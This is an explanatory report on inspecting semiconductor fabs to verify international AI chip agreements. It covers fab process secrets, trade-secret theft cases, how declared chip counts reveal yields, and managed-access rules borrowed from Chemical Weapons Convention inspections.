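# Inspecting semiconductor fabs without exposing their process secrets

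## What inspectors would confirm at a chip fab, and why the fab objects

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon. Only a few companies run fabs that can make the chips used to train the largest AI systems, so several researchers have proposed fabs as a place to verify international agreements on AI. Suppose states agreed to put a certain security circuit into every advanced AI chip and to declare how many such chips they make. Inspectors at the fab could check both promises before the chips are shipped to data centres around the world. But they would be working inside a plant whose owner profits from knowing how to make those chips better than its competitors do, and whose government may regard that knowledge as a matter of national security. No known agreement sends inspectors into a fab for this purpose, and the existing proposals borrow heavily from nuclear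 and chemical weapons inspections.

### From blank wafer to packaged chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab makes many copies of the same chip side by side on the wafer. Each copy is called a die, both before and after it is cut from the wafer. A large AI chip can cover about 800 square millimetres, so sixty-odd fit on one wafer, while a simple controller for a household appliance may fit thousands of times.

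The fab builds the circuit up in layers. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine then uses light to project the layer's pattern onto the film from a plate called a photomask. Other machines etch away material where the pattern leaves it uncovered, lay down new material, or shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The cycle then repeats with the next photomask. For a leading-edge chip, the cycles add up to many hundreds of steps, and a wafer may spend about three months in the plant. The process flow is the ordered list of all the steps, and the process recipe is the settings a machine uses for a given step (gases, temperature, pressure, power, time).

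After the last layer is finished, test equipment touches each die with fine probes and records which ones work. The share of working dies is the yield. A saw then separates the dies, and the good ones go to packaging, where machines mount them on a base with electrical contacts and add a protective cover. For an AI chip, packaging usually also joins the processor to stacks of memory from other fabs. A final round of tests follows. Packaging often happens in another building, sometimes in another country and at another company.

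This division of labour matters for an agreement because the product that a data centre buys does not yet exist when the wafer leaves the fab. A treaty that counts "chips" would need to define them as dies or packaged products, and inspectors who visit only the fab would see only dies. Some required features may also be incomplete at that stage. For example, equipment may write a secret identity key during testing, weeks after the fab built the circuit that holds it.

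A fab's size also makes inspection difficult. Isaacs testified to the US Senate Finance Committee in May 2025 that a modern plant has about 1,200 tools, the industry's word for production machines. Wafers for different products, often for different customers, move among those tools at the same time. An inspection team could hardly follow one product through the whole plant by watching it, and if it did, it would learn a good part of the process flow.

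### The two claims

Inspectors at a fab would check what the host has told them. "Host" here means both the inspected state and the company that runs the plant, since both have information to declare and to protect.

One claim inspectors would check is that the chips have the governance features an agreement requires, which are circuits or properties such as a protected identity key or a limit on a chip's links to other chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how such features could be used. Inspectors at a data centre could compare unique chip identifiers with a declared inventory, and mechanisms in a chip's low-level software could signal when an operator connects more chips together than the rules allow. Inspectors would look at the fab because these checks depend on the features being built into the silicon and working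 as described.

The other claim is that the declared numbers are true. If a state says a plant made a certain number of AI chips last quarter, the plant must have made that number, and no uncounted chips can have left it.

The claims depend on each other. A fab could produce a fully compliant batch for the inspectors and a second, undeclared batch without the identity key. Checking the features of the first batch would reveal nothing wrong. So the count has to cover everything in the plant that could be an AI chip, including wafers that the host says are for something else, and inspectors have to draw their samples from everything counted.

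A false number can also come from an undeclared plant, and inspections of declared fabs do little about that. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how an early system for verifying nuclear non-proliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The weapon programmes it missed all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. A secret leading-edge fab would probably be harder to hide than a small nuclear site because the machines it needs are rare. Wasil and colleagues nonetheless list concealed manufacturing capability as the way to evade fab inspections, and they would rely on satellites, customs data and informants to help detect it.

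Neither claim is about how the chips are made. An inspector can establish that a die contains a working key circuit without learning the temperature at which the fab deposited any of its layers, and can count wafers without knowing what happens to them inside a machine. If the evidence for the two claims were separate from everything else in the building, the fab would have little to object to.

The evidence that inspectors need can also reveal process secrets. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and declares 36,000 working chips. Anyone who sees both the wafer count and the chip count can calculate that the yield is 60 percent, a number that the company may not tell even its own investors. Checking a chip's features can also expose secrets. To confirm that a circuit is present and matches the agreed design, someone may have to open a die and examine it under a microscope,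 which also shows the transistors. The fab objects mostly to what inspectors would learn in this way while doing legitimate work. The objection would stand even if every inspector were honest, because an honest expert who later takes a job in industry cannot forget what she has seen.

### Proposals for inspecting fabs

Baker's report is the earliest of the proposals considered here. Baker mainly studies how states verified nuclear arms control, and asks whether the same methods would work for AI agreements that rely on mechanisms built into chips. Baker reasons that confirming that those mechanisms are present and intact would presumably require inspections. In an appendix, Baker sketches how this might work through chip accounts, a running record of cutting-edge chips from manufacture onwards, with fab inspections as one part of the scheme. Baker calls the scheme hypothetical and says it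 is not a policy suggestion.

Baker argues that with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. This is partly based on the record of past treaties. In each of three families (non-proliferation, US-Soviet and later US-Russian arms limits, and test bans), the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. But Baker also notes that these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, so the sample is small.

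Secrecy is the more important part of the argument for a fab, and the nuclear comparison is weaker there. Baker's summary addresses the companies and agencies that *use* AI chips and fear for their data and software. The proposed answer is to develop methods that check a chip while protecting whatever runs on it. Baker adds that states in the nuclear case tolerated inspectors and their equipment being physically close to sensitive things. But a chip maker's secret lies in the object under inspection and in the machines around it, so a method that hides a customer's software does not protect the process recipe. The nuclear precedent is still relevant, because Baker finds that commercial secrecy and national industrial competitiveness were among the pressures in those negotiations, and agreements were reached anyway. Firms and states have therefore accepted some exposure before, though this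 doesn't establish that they would accept the exposure of process secrets.

Wasil and colleagues discuss fabs more directly, listing fab inspections as one of ten verification methods. Inspections would establish both how many chips a fab makes and whether production conforms to any agreement on hardware. To check conformity, they suggest that inspectors look at a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production". They propose estimating quantity indirectly, using the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. Inspectors could also infer what class of chip a plant could make from the presence of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the newest generation of chips requires and only the Dutch company ASML builds. Wasil and colleagues also mention continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at the site all the time.

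A host could permit most of the indirect measures without showing anyone a wafer, but they establish only the most a plant could produce. If a plant could make 100,000 AI chips a month and declares 40,000, counting its machines cannot show whether the remaining capacity goes to phone processors or to undeclared AI chips. The measures can therefore catch a wildly false declaration, but little else.

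Sampling midway through production is the more powerful idea, and the more alarming one for the fab. Some structures are easier to see before later layers of metal cover them, and a host that does not know which wafer the inspectors will take, or when, finds it harder to prepare a special one. But a half-finished wafer also reveals much more than a finished chip. Competitors already buy finished chips and take them apart, but they cannot buy a wafer that stopped at step 400. Such a wafer still has temporary films on it that a later step would have removed, and an expert could use it to work out something about the order of the steps.

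Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors may receive limited access to preserve privacy or trade secrets. Their example comes from AI developers and data centres, where inspectors would see enough to rule out a forbidden training run without seeing what tasks the machines are performing. Their paper is a survey of ten methods with a few paragraphs on each, and it does not specify which wafers, rooms and records inspectors would be allowed to see at a fab.

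### Whether states would agree to it

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year. They assume strong political will in doing so, and they state low confidence in the rating. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sound much more doubtful. They do not expect states and firms to accept joint verification of leading-edge production unless somebody finds a method that protects their secrets. (They also have technical doubts about checking finished chips, which are a separate matter.)

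These positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Scher and Thiergart ask how soon inspections could start once governments badly want them, while Harack and colleagues ask whether governments and companies would come to want them. Someone could consistently believe that inspectors could be inside a fab within a year of a decision to inspect, and that nobody will make that decision.

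Both can also be right because "fab inspection" covers a range of things. At one end, a team has wide access to the plant and takes wafers away to a laboratory of its choice. This needs trained people and ordinary equipment, and could probably begin soon, but it would expose so much that states would tolerate it only under something like emergency conditions. At the other end, an inspection reveals very little beyond the answers to the two questions. States could accept this with far less political will, but someone has to develop the methods first, and both sides have to convince themselves that the methods work and hide nothing. The inspection that could be ready within a year is therefore probably not the one that a chip company might accept in normal times. Baker's view fits between the two camps, since privacy-preserving methods for checking hardware are among the preparations that the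 optimistic conclusion depends on.

It is harder to say how much weight to give the assumption of political will, because political will can change quickly. In Baker's account, Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and the shock led policymakers to strengthen the system greatly. A serious AI incident might do the same for chips. Baker also observes that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, which suggests starting small. Fab inspections might begin at older plants, where the process secrets are worth less, and give both sides practice. But older plants do not make the chips that would matter most to an AI agreement, and a company's leading process will be just as valuable when inspectors eventually reach it.

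Reciprocity also helps less with fabs than with missile bases, where two states that inspect each other give up something roughly comparable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If that is even roughly correct, mutual access to fabs would teach Chinese inspectors much more than American or allied ones, and the companies with the best processes would have the most to lose. This seems to be the strongest reason for Harack and colleagues' doubt. It also means that any deal between the two countries is likely to require protection for secrets, however strong the political will.

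### Where diplomacy stands

None of the recent US-China or allied announcements on AI, as governments and the press have described them, provides for fab inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after a summit in September 2026 the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. By mid-November the channel was not yet operational, according to the US broadcaster VOA, which also reported that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. The signatories promise to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including the knowledge used to produce it. They do not include China or Taiwan, where much of the world's leading-edge production takes place.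 When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the guardrails would apply. Bessent described a further understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The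 two governments were moving apart on chips, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including access through data centres abroad. In early December the two leaders were still days away from another meeting, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

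## Which fab information is secret, and from whom

It would not make sense for the host to protect every secret an inspector might see in the same way. Competitors can already buy and photograph some of what the host would prefer to hide. Other information, such as the settings on a machine's screen, is very useful to a competitor but of almost no use to an inspector. Production numbers and similar information are harder to handle because inspectors need them and competitors want them.

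### One etch step and its recipe

Suppose the fab has to cut narrow trenches into a layer of silicon. A robot arm places the wafer in a sealed chamber, and pumps draw out the air. The machine lets in a thin mixture of gases, often containing chlorine or bromine, and radio-frequency power turns them into a plasma, a gas of charged and highly reactive particles. The particles remove silicon wherever the patterned film leaves it bare. A separate power supply pulls the charged particles straight down, so the trench gets deeper without getting much wider.

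The recipe for this step sets the flow of each gas, the pressure, both power levels, the temperature of the plate under the wafer, and the time or signal at which the machine stops. It may have several stages, such as a gentle one at the end that clears the bottom of the trench without damaging the layer beneath. The settings also affect each other. More downward power gives straighter walls but wears away the protective film faster, and a gas mixture that slows the wear may leave residue in the trench. Even five values for each of seven settings would give 78,125 combinations. Theory and experience let engineers try far fewer, but every trial still uses wafers and machine time.

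The problem is much larger for a whole process flow because the steps affect one another. The etch works only if the layer has the right thickness, which another machine set several steps earlier. A later hot step can move atoms that an earlier step placed carefully. Engineers may also wait weeks for an electrical test to show whether a change early in the flow helped. A rival with the complete flow, recipes included, starts from a combination that works and can skip many of the trials.

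### What stolen recipes have been worth

Court cases offer the best public evidence of how much stolen process information helps a competitor. South Korean prosecutors say that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started from a stolen Samsung document called a Process Recipe Plan. CXMT is now China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. TechSpot reports that the document lists roughly 600 steps with their temperatures and pressures, and that Samsung spent five years and well over a billion dollars on the specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* mentions that the document also includes gas flow ratios and settings for the light-sensitive film.

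The theft needed little equipment. A Samsung process engineer allegedly copied the specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016 and carried them out of the company, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. He is still wanted by Interpol. Another former Samsung employee, who used the plan at CXMT, was sentenced to seven years in prison, reduced to five on appeal.

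The prosecution's account also bears on how much an inspector could learn from memory alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which relies on a Korean report of leaked court documents, describes how CXMT first tried to work from the combined memories of the engineers it had hired from Samsung. Apparently that was not enough, and the company turned to the written plan. The evidence is weak, because the attempt seems to have lasted only about a month. But if people who had worked on a process for years could not easily rebuild it from memory, an inspector who walks past the machines for a few days is very unlikely to. A notebook or phone camera would be far more dangerous than her memory, though she might still remember a single useful fact, such as an unexpected material, that could help a rival stuck on that step.

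Even the written plan did not produce a working fab by itself. According to the prosecution, CXMT's roadmap had wafer production starting in August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* reports that the company began mass production in 2019 with an older, 22-nanometre-class process and reached the 18-nanometre class only in 2023. That was about seven years after the alleged theft, longer than Samsung took to develop the process. But CXMT had started with no research facilities, and Tom's Hardware estimates that a newcomer normally needs around five years per generation. According to the article, a company with a copied recipe still needs the same or compatible machines and has to adjust them. So the phrase "saves years of trials" seems right, though years of other work remain.

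TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, sued the Shanghai-based chip maker SMIC in San Francisco in December 2003. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that TSMC's evidence included an e-mail in which an SMIC executive asked a TSMC employee for the "detailed process flow" of six kinds of chip. TSMC said the e-mail also asked for process targets and equipment types. One former SMIC employee estimated that 90 percent of one of SMIC's process flows came from TSMC. SMIC called the filings a "courtroom smear campaign", according to South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*.

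SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay TSMC $175 million over six years, Sandburg (2005) reported. TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken the agreement, and asked for more than $1 billion. A California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, and the companies settled before the jury could decide on damages. SMIC had already paid $135 million and agreed to pay another $200 million, TSMC (2009) announced. It also gave TSMC about 8 percent of its shares, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Settles All Pending Lawsuits with TSMC*. These sums are only a rough guide to what the secrets were worth, since a settlement also depends on legal risk and on what the defendant can pay.

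Companies could in principle rely on patents, but a patent requires them to publish an invention that may be out of date within a few years. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors & the World Trade Organization* (2020) cites estimates that trade secrets make up as much as 80 percent of the value of intellectual property in knowledge-intensive industries. This figure should not carry much weight, because the association lobbies for stronger protection and the figure goes back to a 2010 consultancy report. Trade secrets are still important to these companies, because a leaked recipe cannot become secret again, whereas a company that loses a patent dispute still owns its other patents.

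### What a finished chip reveals

Specialised firms buy finished chips, remove the packaging, strip the die layer by layer or slice through it, and photograph it under an electron microscope. They can work out the circuit layout, the dimensions of transistors and wires, and the materials used. The Semiconductor Industry Association notes that international trade rules protect chip layouts from copying but make an exception for reverse engineering.

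A microscope can show the width and depth of a trench in a finished chip, but many combinations of gas, pressure and power could have produced it. Experts can infer part of the order of the steps, because some layers must lie beneath others, but they can't see the temporary films the fab has already removed. A working chip also carries no trace of failed trials, and one good die doesn't show what share of the dies made alongside it were bad or how that share changed over the years.

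Tom's Hardware points out that a recipe does not necessarily contain the transistor's full architecture, but that a rival can get this by tearing down products on sale, and that experienced engineers could reconstruct much of the technology from both together. A finished chip can also reveal something about the process used to make it. TSMC said it had confirmed SMIC's use of stolen secrets by examining an SMIC chip bought on the open market. TSMC presumably knew which traces to look for because it could compare the chip with its own process. Someone who didn't know the process would find it much harder to work out the recipe from the same traces.

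Teardown firms have already examined the Chinese chips that an AI agreement would be most likely to cover. The Canadian firm TechInsights (2025) announced that it had analysed the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI processor, and released the results to subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights concluded TSMC had made the processor dies and found components from the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples. TechInsights also reports, in *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*, that its analysis of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip confirmed a new SMIC process called N+3. It offers customers measurements of the process and a comparison with the industry's 5-nanometre generation, which would help them judge what AI chips SMIC could make.

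Commercial secrecy would therefore be a weak reason for a host to refuse inspectors a finished die of a type already on sale. The host would have a much stronger case if the chip had not been launched yet or if its own government were the only customer. A chip can also reveal sensitive facts unrelated to the process, as the Huawei example shows. US export controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production, so the origin of those dies was politically sensitive even though it revealed nothing new about how TSMC makes chips.

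### Who owns the secrets

The fab owns the process flow, the recipes it has developed and the yield history, but it often doesn't own the chip design. Nvidia, for example, designs AI chips and pays TSMC to make them. The layout and the information in the photomasks belong to the designer, so a fab that gave inspectors access to a customer's die without permission would be disclosing the customer's information. The plant's other customers may have nothing to do with the AI agreement, and each may regard the size of its orders as confidential.

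The fab's suppliers have secrets too. Toolmakers guard the insides of their machines and the control software, so an inspector who looks into a chamber opened for maintenance may learn more about the toolmaker than about the fab. Some chemical suppliers withhold ingredients even from the fab, which may not know exactly what it is using. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System*, a study of a South Korean chip maker, found that about 40 percent of the chemical products there contained at least one substance whose identity the supplier kept secret.

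Fabs also keep secrets from their suppliers. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies machines to TSMC. He asked former colleagues about the etching equipment in TSMC's new 2-nanometre process because Tokyo Electron wanted to improve its machines and win more orders, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). The colleagues logged in to TSMC's database remotely, and phone photographs of the screens captured more than ten documents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025.

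In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, the two colleagues to three and two years, and another TSMC engineer to six. It fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million, almost US$5 million, but allowed the company to avoid the fine by paying the same total to TSMC and the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals on 30 July, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron had said it found no evidence that the technology had reached third parties.

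Tokyo Electron builds etching machines and knows well what they can do, but it did not know enough about how TSMC used them in its process. A fab might therefore worry almost as much about inspectors hired from toolmakers as about inspectors hired from competing fabs.

Governments also restrict what a fab may reveal. The Taiwanese convictions fell partly under the National Security Act, which protects "national core key technologies". South Korea keeps lists of protected technologies, which include contract chip production at the 30-nanometre class or below, according to Samsung's *Tech for All > Security*. A company willing to show something may therefore need its government's permission. The government may also have its own reasons for secrecy, such as military chip production or a dependence on foreign parts. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency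 and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

The list of machines is an especially awkward state secret if the fab is under sanctions. Export restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment limit even what Korean companies can install in their own plants in China, according to AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors East Asian economies. Chinese companies nonetheless have a great deal of foreign equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in a passage that TechPowerUp quotes, puts the American, Dutch and Japanese equipment behind Huawei's Ascend chips in the tens of billions. (This is a second-hand figure, and it does not separate machines bought legally from the rest.)

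A toolmaker can usually use a machine's serial number to look up who first bought it and when. A list of serial numbers could therefore show that a machine reached the plant after an export ban, or that a front company bought it. Letting inspectors in might then expose the host to new sanctions and its suppliers to prosecution. The host would have good reason to withhold the list even if it were fully honouring the AI agreement, so inspectors could not take a refusal as a sign of undeclared chips. The inspecting state might want the list more for its export-control cases than for the agreement. The two sides would probably have to settle in advance whether inspectors may record where a machine came from.

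### How a chip count reveals the yield

Anyone who has both the wafer count and the chip count has the yield, and a simple model then also gives the density of defects on the wafers. The model assumes that tiny flaws, such as dust particles, land on the wafer at random and that a single flaw ruins a die. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average and a die has an area of A square centimetres, the average die receives A × D defects. The probability that a die receives none, and therefore works, is

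Y = exp(−AD)

where Y is the yield and exp is the exponential function. Large dies suffer most, since each offers more room for a defect to land.

Suppose a fab declares that it started 1,000 wafers with 60 die sites each and obtained 27,000 good dies. There were 60,000 sites, so the yield is 45 percent. The die area, about 8 square centimetres here, is easy to measure in an opened package. Solving the formula for D gives −ln(0.45) / 8, or about 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

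D is more revealing than the yield itself because it describes the production line, not just one product. With the same D, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 90 percent, and a chip of 4 square centimetres about 67 percent. Someone who reads a declaration about AI chips can therefore estimate the yields of other customers' products on the same process. A customer can use such numbers to estimate what each good die costs the fab and bargain over the price. A competitor can see whether it is ahead or behind, and quarterly declarations would also show how fast the fab is improving. If the fab is under sanctions, D also helps foreign governments estimate how many AI chips its country could make from a given number of wafers.

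One of the model's limits is that it ignores clustering. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies get many and others none. More dies then survive than the formula predicts for the same average D, and someone who calculates D from the yield will underestimate it. A common correction adds a parameter for clustering. With moderate clustering, the estimate of D in the example becomes about 0.12 instead of 0.1.

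Chips sold with faulty parts switched off cause a larger error. AI processors contain many copies of the same computing unit, and a company can disable a few broken ones and sell the chip anyway. Suppose 9,000 of the 27,000 good dies have disabled units. Then only 18,000 dies, or 30 percent, were free of serious defects, and D is 0.15, which is 50 percent higher. Timing also matters because this quarter's good dies come largely from wafers that the fab started last quarter. Some wafers also break or fail as a whole, and the formula doesn't account for them.

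If D were 0.3, the yield on the same die would be about 9 percent, so even a crude estimate is enough to distinguish a mature process from a struggling one. An outsider with figures for two products with different die sizes can also begin to correct for clustering. The fab can best protect itself by not disclosing the number of wafers and the number of good dies together, which requires a way to confirm the count without revealing the yield.

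### When an ordinary record becomes sensitive

A fab may want to protect its reports on workers' exposure to hazardous substances as well as its production numbers, though both look innocuous. South Korean employers must measure this exposure and file a report with the labour office every six months. Former Samsung plant workers who developed leukaemia or lymphoma, and their families, requested these reports as evidence that the work had caused the illness. The labour ministry decided to release them, and Samsung challenged the decision in court.

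A committee of semiconductor experts under the trade ministry sided with Samsung in April 2018. It found that the company's work environment reports named processes, chemicals and quantities, from which a reader could infer core technology. An appeal court in Suwon also ruled largely for Samsung in 2020, as Lee reported in *Samsung Electronics Work Environment Report Is a Trade Secret*. The judges thought the reports would let someone infer the layout of processes and equipment, the plant's capacity, production trends and the degree of automation. They also noted that the hazards and measured exposure levels could be disclosed. The dispute was mainly about the context of each measurement, such as the process name and location.

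In a parallel case, however, another appeal court decided that Samsung could safely disclose some of that context, and ordered the release of items such as the process measured, the name of the department or process and the work location. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2021, according to Choi, in *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*. The two appeal courts thus disagreed about much the same entries in the same kind of document. Both were considering release to the public, which carries more risk than a confidential look by a few inspectors. But judges who had months to decide and experts on both sides could not agree on what a process name reveals, so a host and an inspection team are unlikely to settle it at the clean room door. They would need to go through the documents item by item beforehand.

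The table does this for six items that inspectors might ask for. Its ratings and default treatments are illustrative and don't come from any treaty or published proposal. The floor plan rates higher than one might expect partly because of the Suwon judgment. Another reason is that TSMC suspected as early as 2002 that a former manager had sent SMIC information on the design of TSMC's new fabs (TIPLO, *Former employee of TSMC suspected of giving away 12-inch chip fab secrets*, 2002).

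| Item | Value for compliance | Value to a rival | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Medium: limits how much the plant could produce | Medium to high: exact models hint at the process, and serial numbers may expose export breaches | Show types and numbers of machines; withhold models, serial numbers and suppliers |
| Floor plan | Medium: shows where wafers could be stored or leave uncounted | Medium: suggests capacity, automation and the order of work | Show rooms, doors and wafer routes; leave out the positions of machines |
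| Wafer starts | High: the count begins here | Medium alone, high next to the number of good dies | Let inspectors verify the number, but keep it apart from the number of good dies |
| Recipe screen | Almost none | Very high | Cover it or switch it off; allow no cameras nearby |
| Finished die | High: contains the circuits that the agreement requires | Low if the chip is on sale, high before launch | Let inspectors choose samples; limit the examination to agreed features |
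| Test log | High: records which dies work | Very high: contains the yield and the pattern of defects | Keep the log closed; release only agreed answers |

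## Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Chemical companies have faced a similar problem since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but some of their ingredients are also used to make inks, flame retardants and medicines, so international inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. A plant's owner may have spent years finding the right catalyst or reaction temperature and does not want to reveal either. The treaty addresses this mainly through managed access, a set of rules that allow a host to limit what inspectors see while still letting them determine whether the plant complies.

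The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out most of the rules on inspections and secrecy in two annexes, the Verification Annex and the Confidentiality Annex. Both bind states just as the main articles do, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains.

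### Routine inspections of industry

The Convention sorts the chemicals it covers into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that states have developed or used as weapons and that have almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, although some, such as phosgene, have also served as weapons. Inspectors also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

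Member states declare these plants every year. For a Schedule 2 plant, the declaration gives the owner, the location, the plant's capacity, the amounts it handled in the past year and what it expects to do in the next. For a Schedule 3 plant, the state gives the output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and it can do the same for plants that make unlisted chemicals. A fab could also use a range to conceal its exact yield. If it declared 1,000 wafers with 60 die sites each, but only "20,000 to 40,000" good dies, a reader would learn only that the yield was between a third and two thirds. But the fab could hide up to 20,000 undeclared dies within that range.

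How much notice a plant gets and how long the inspection lasts depend on the class of plant. The two sides can agree to extend an inspection. The table below combines the Verification Annex with two guides for companies: *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), from UKNA, the British authority that escorts the inspectors.

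| Class of plant | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Facility agreement | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 for the first inspection) | No fixed limit | Required | Unimpeded |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Required, unless both sides agree to do without | Unimpeded at the declared plant; managed elsewhere on the site, unless a facility agreement sets other terms |
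| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Only if the host asks for one | Unimpeded at the declared plant; by agreement elsewhere |
| Large producers of unlisted chemicals | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Only if the host asks for one | Managed at the plant itself; by agreement elsewhere |

A facility agreement is a document that the inspected state and the OPCW negotiate in advance for one site. It follows a model text and settles which areas inspectors may enter, how they take and analyse samples, which records they may see, which instruments they may use and where confidential papers stay. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors draft it during their first visit, and the two sides have 90 days after the visit to conclude it. The two sides can therefore argue about most secrets in a meeting room, with time to consult engineers and lawyers. Judging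 by the Samsung cases, a fab would need facility agreements more than any other part of the system.

As the access column shows, producers of unlisted chemicals have a right to manage access even to the plant under inspection, while makers of more dangerous chemicals do not. This makes sense if states accept more exposure where the danger is greater. A fab that makes leading AI chips would matter as much to an AI agreement as a Schedule 1 or 2 plant matters to the Convention, which is a reason to give inspectors unimpeded access. But its secrets are worth so much that the host would insist on the most protective treatment.

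During the inspection, the host gathers much of the information itself. Inspectors choose what they want to examine, but they may not operate the plant. If they want a photograph, a representative of the host takes it, and each side keeps a copy. If they want a sample, the host's staff normally take it while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep a portion or a duplicate. Inspectors can interview employees only in the presence of the host's representatives, who may object to a question they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team gives the host the question in writing and can report a refusal to answer. The list of areas that inspectors may visit at a Schedule 2 or 3 plant includes supply lines, storage and waste treatment, but only the "external aspect" of the reaction vessels.

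The inspectors then use the plant's records to calculate a mass balance for each listed chemical, which UKNA describes as a comparison of what the plant bought, made, used, sold, threw away and lost over one to three years. If a large quantity is missing, someone may have diverted it. The same figures can show how efficiently the plant turns raw material into product, much as a wafer count and a chip count show a fab's yield. The Convention has no provision for hiding these figures from the inspectors, so the company has to rely on their discretion.

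### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections go only to declared plants. A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at any place under the other's control, declared or not, but Article IX requires it to give its grounds. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, votes within 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. The host receives the request at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

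Under Part X of the Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the requesting state draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. Within 24 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the host either accepts this line or proposes another, which must enclose all of the requested area. The host therefore cannot use the negotiation to leave a building out, but it can gain time, and a wider line keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings at the start.

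If the two sides disagree, the host takes the team to the host's proposed perimeter within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the talks continue there. If they still disagree after another 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must let the team into the requested area by the end of these 108 hours. At a declared site, if the requested perimeter fits inside the declared one, the host must take the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and grant access after a briefing of at most three hours. The inspection then lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

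The following table shows the fastest and slowest cases in the Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin, in hours from the team's arrival in the country. Apart from the minimum notice in the first row, the figures are the latest times allowed.

| Event | Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | Undeclared site, perimeter in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Host receives the request | −12 | −12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
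| Team reaches the perimeter | 24 | 36 |
| Perimeter becomes final | 24 | 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

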